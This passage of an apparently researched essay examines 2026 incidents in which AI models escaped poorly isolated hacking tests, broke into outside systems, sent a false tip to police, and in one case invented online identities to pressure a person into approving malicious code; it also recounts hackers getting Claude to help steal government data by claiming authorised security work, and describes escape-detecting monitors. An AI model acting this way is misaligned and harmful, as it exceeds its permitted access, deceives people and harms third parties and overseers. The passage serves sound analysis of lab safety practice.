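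The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

There is no sign that a launch date contributed to this. Somebody wrote an incomplete list of prohibitions, a mistake people can make without being in a hurry. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Anthropic's review began in July with its hacking tests and looked for the most serious cases first, which is a partly reassuring reason for the delay. But the company was letting a model act on random websites without anyone noticing what it did there. Calcalist quotes a critic who was particularly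 concerned that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seemed to have detected its earlier incidents as they happened.

Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that checks whether a model is trying to escape a test or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If this works as described, a lab can fix the weak step without slowing its releases much.

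### Break-ins at Anthropic and Meta

Claude models had also broken into four outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The same outside partner had built the tests in all four cases.

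On 6 August Meta disclosed a similar incident, in which one of its models got onto the internet and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, a security company it had hired, and promised a report once it had finished investigating (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*).

CNBC then reported that Irregular was the testing company in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026). Three labs with different cultures may have had similar accidents partly because they shared a supplier. The labs still had a duty to check that the tests were isolated. Experts who spoke to Axios traced the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built (Axios' *Humans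 are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026)).

### Why did a cautious lab have incidents too?

Culture may matter less than the technology. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to launch or rival to beat. When it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute documented 19 such actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code.

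Working without commercial pressure did not protect the institute. But it had deliberately given the models internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. The technology creates the danger, but the same models could not have affected anyone else from a properly isolated computer, so people's habits still determine how much of that danger reaches others.

Another possibility is that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse unrelated to hacking tests. It also reports that a few contractors at outside companies exploited a flaw to use models without permission. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests, while Anthropic was withholding the model from the public as too dangerous. Anthropic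 closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip.

Or Anthropic may have looked harder. It found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test. That search didn't find a fourth because it had missed some of the tests with internet access. Anthropic came across the fourth in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

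The enormous search found the same four break-ins again and nothing else as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that misses 30 percent of such cases would still find all four about 24 percent of the time, and Anthropic was using Claude to investigate Claude. When the company looked for milder misbehaviour, it found more, including the false tip. Most labs have published nothing comparable, so a short list of known incidents at a rival may only mean that nobody has searched.

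All three explanations could be partly true, and better data could separate them. To find out how much misbehaviour depends on the technology, an outside tester could test every lab's models on the same tasks with the same safeguards and publish the rates. To measure the effect of hurry, a lab could compare escapes per thousand runs between its teams with a fixed launch date and those without one. If the teams with a launch date had more escapes while using the same models for similar work, the difference would be unlikely to come from the technology.

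An auditor could measure how well each lab finds incidents by secretly planting fake ones in its records. Suppose two labs do the same amount of testing. The first reports 40 real incidents and finds 80 of 100 planted ones, so it probably had about 50 real incidents. The second reports only 20 real incidents but finds just 20 of 100 planted ones, so it probably had about 100, twice as many as the first.

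### The argument from the record

Defenders of fast releases can point out that the disasters critics fear haven't happened. Labs have released many powerful models since 2022, hundreds of millions of people use them every week, and nobody has traced a mass-casualty attack to one. Most of the worst incidents of 2026 happened in tests with safeguards switched off, conditions that the UK institute stressed "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public".

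Speed can even improve safety, because a new model may behave better than the one it replaces. For example, GPT-6 Astra was much less likely to cheat in OpenAI's hacking tests than GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers kept using Sol every week that OpenAI held Astra back. Iterative deployment also reveals problems that laboratory tests would have missed.

A careful lab's delay may also put a careless one in the lead. If the careful lab waits three months and its careless rival is one month behind, the rival will have the best model on the market for two months. It will win customers and investment, and it can use its model to help build the next one. The public then gets the less carefully tested product anyway. This argument is strong when the labs are nearly level, but it doesn't justify haste by a lab whose careless rivals are six months behind.

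AI systems have been linked to some serious harms. TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that hackers used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, in a theft that affected 195 million taxpayer records. Claude refused at first, but the hackers said they were taking part in an authorised search for security flaws and kept trying until it helped. Families also blame ChatGPT for several deaths, though no court has yet ruled on their claims.

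Models may have done little harm partly because testers found the worst flaws before release, so the record does not show that the checks were unnecessary. A lab that cut back on testing could not count on the same results.

### Why a short record says little about rare disasters

Even a perfect record would leave room for a large risk. If each release independently has a chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through *n* releases without one is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. That chance falls below 5 percent, a threshold statisticians often use for a surprising result, once *p* exceeds about 3 divided by *n*.

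100 releases without a disaster are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to about 3 percent per release. If the risk were 3 percent, the next 50 releases would have a 78 percent chance of including at least one disaster. To rule out a risk above 1 in 1,000, the industry would need about 3,000 clean releases.

NASA's history shows how this can go wrong. After the loss of Challenger, shuttles flew 87 missions without a fatal accident, although foam repeatedly came off the tank. By the same rule, that record was compatible with a risk of up to about 3.4 percent per flight. Columbia was lost on the next flight. Over the whole programme, NASA lost 2 of 135 flights, or about 1.5 percent.

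The formula probably underestimates the risk from AI, because it assumes that every release is equally risky. A hundred safe launches of chatbots that could barely write a program are little evidence about the safety of a model that can break into well-defended computers by itself. The formula also assumes that releases are independent, but if ten models share the same safeguards, their clean records are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. And the record could never show a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to check it.

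However, 3 percent is only the highest risk that fits the record, and zero risk fits it too. The same arithmetic would apply to the first hundred releases of a harmless calculator. Critics therefore need another reason to think a disaster is possible. The break-ins provide one, because models reached real targets that their developers had not meant them to attack.

Near misses are also common enough to study. A lab that records 200 attempted escapes a year can find out within months whether a new safeguard has halved them, while learning this from disasters might take decades. The lesson of Texas City still applies, because a safeguard that stops the common, clumsy escapes may not stop a rare, skilful one.
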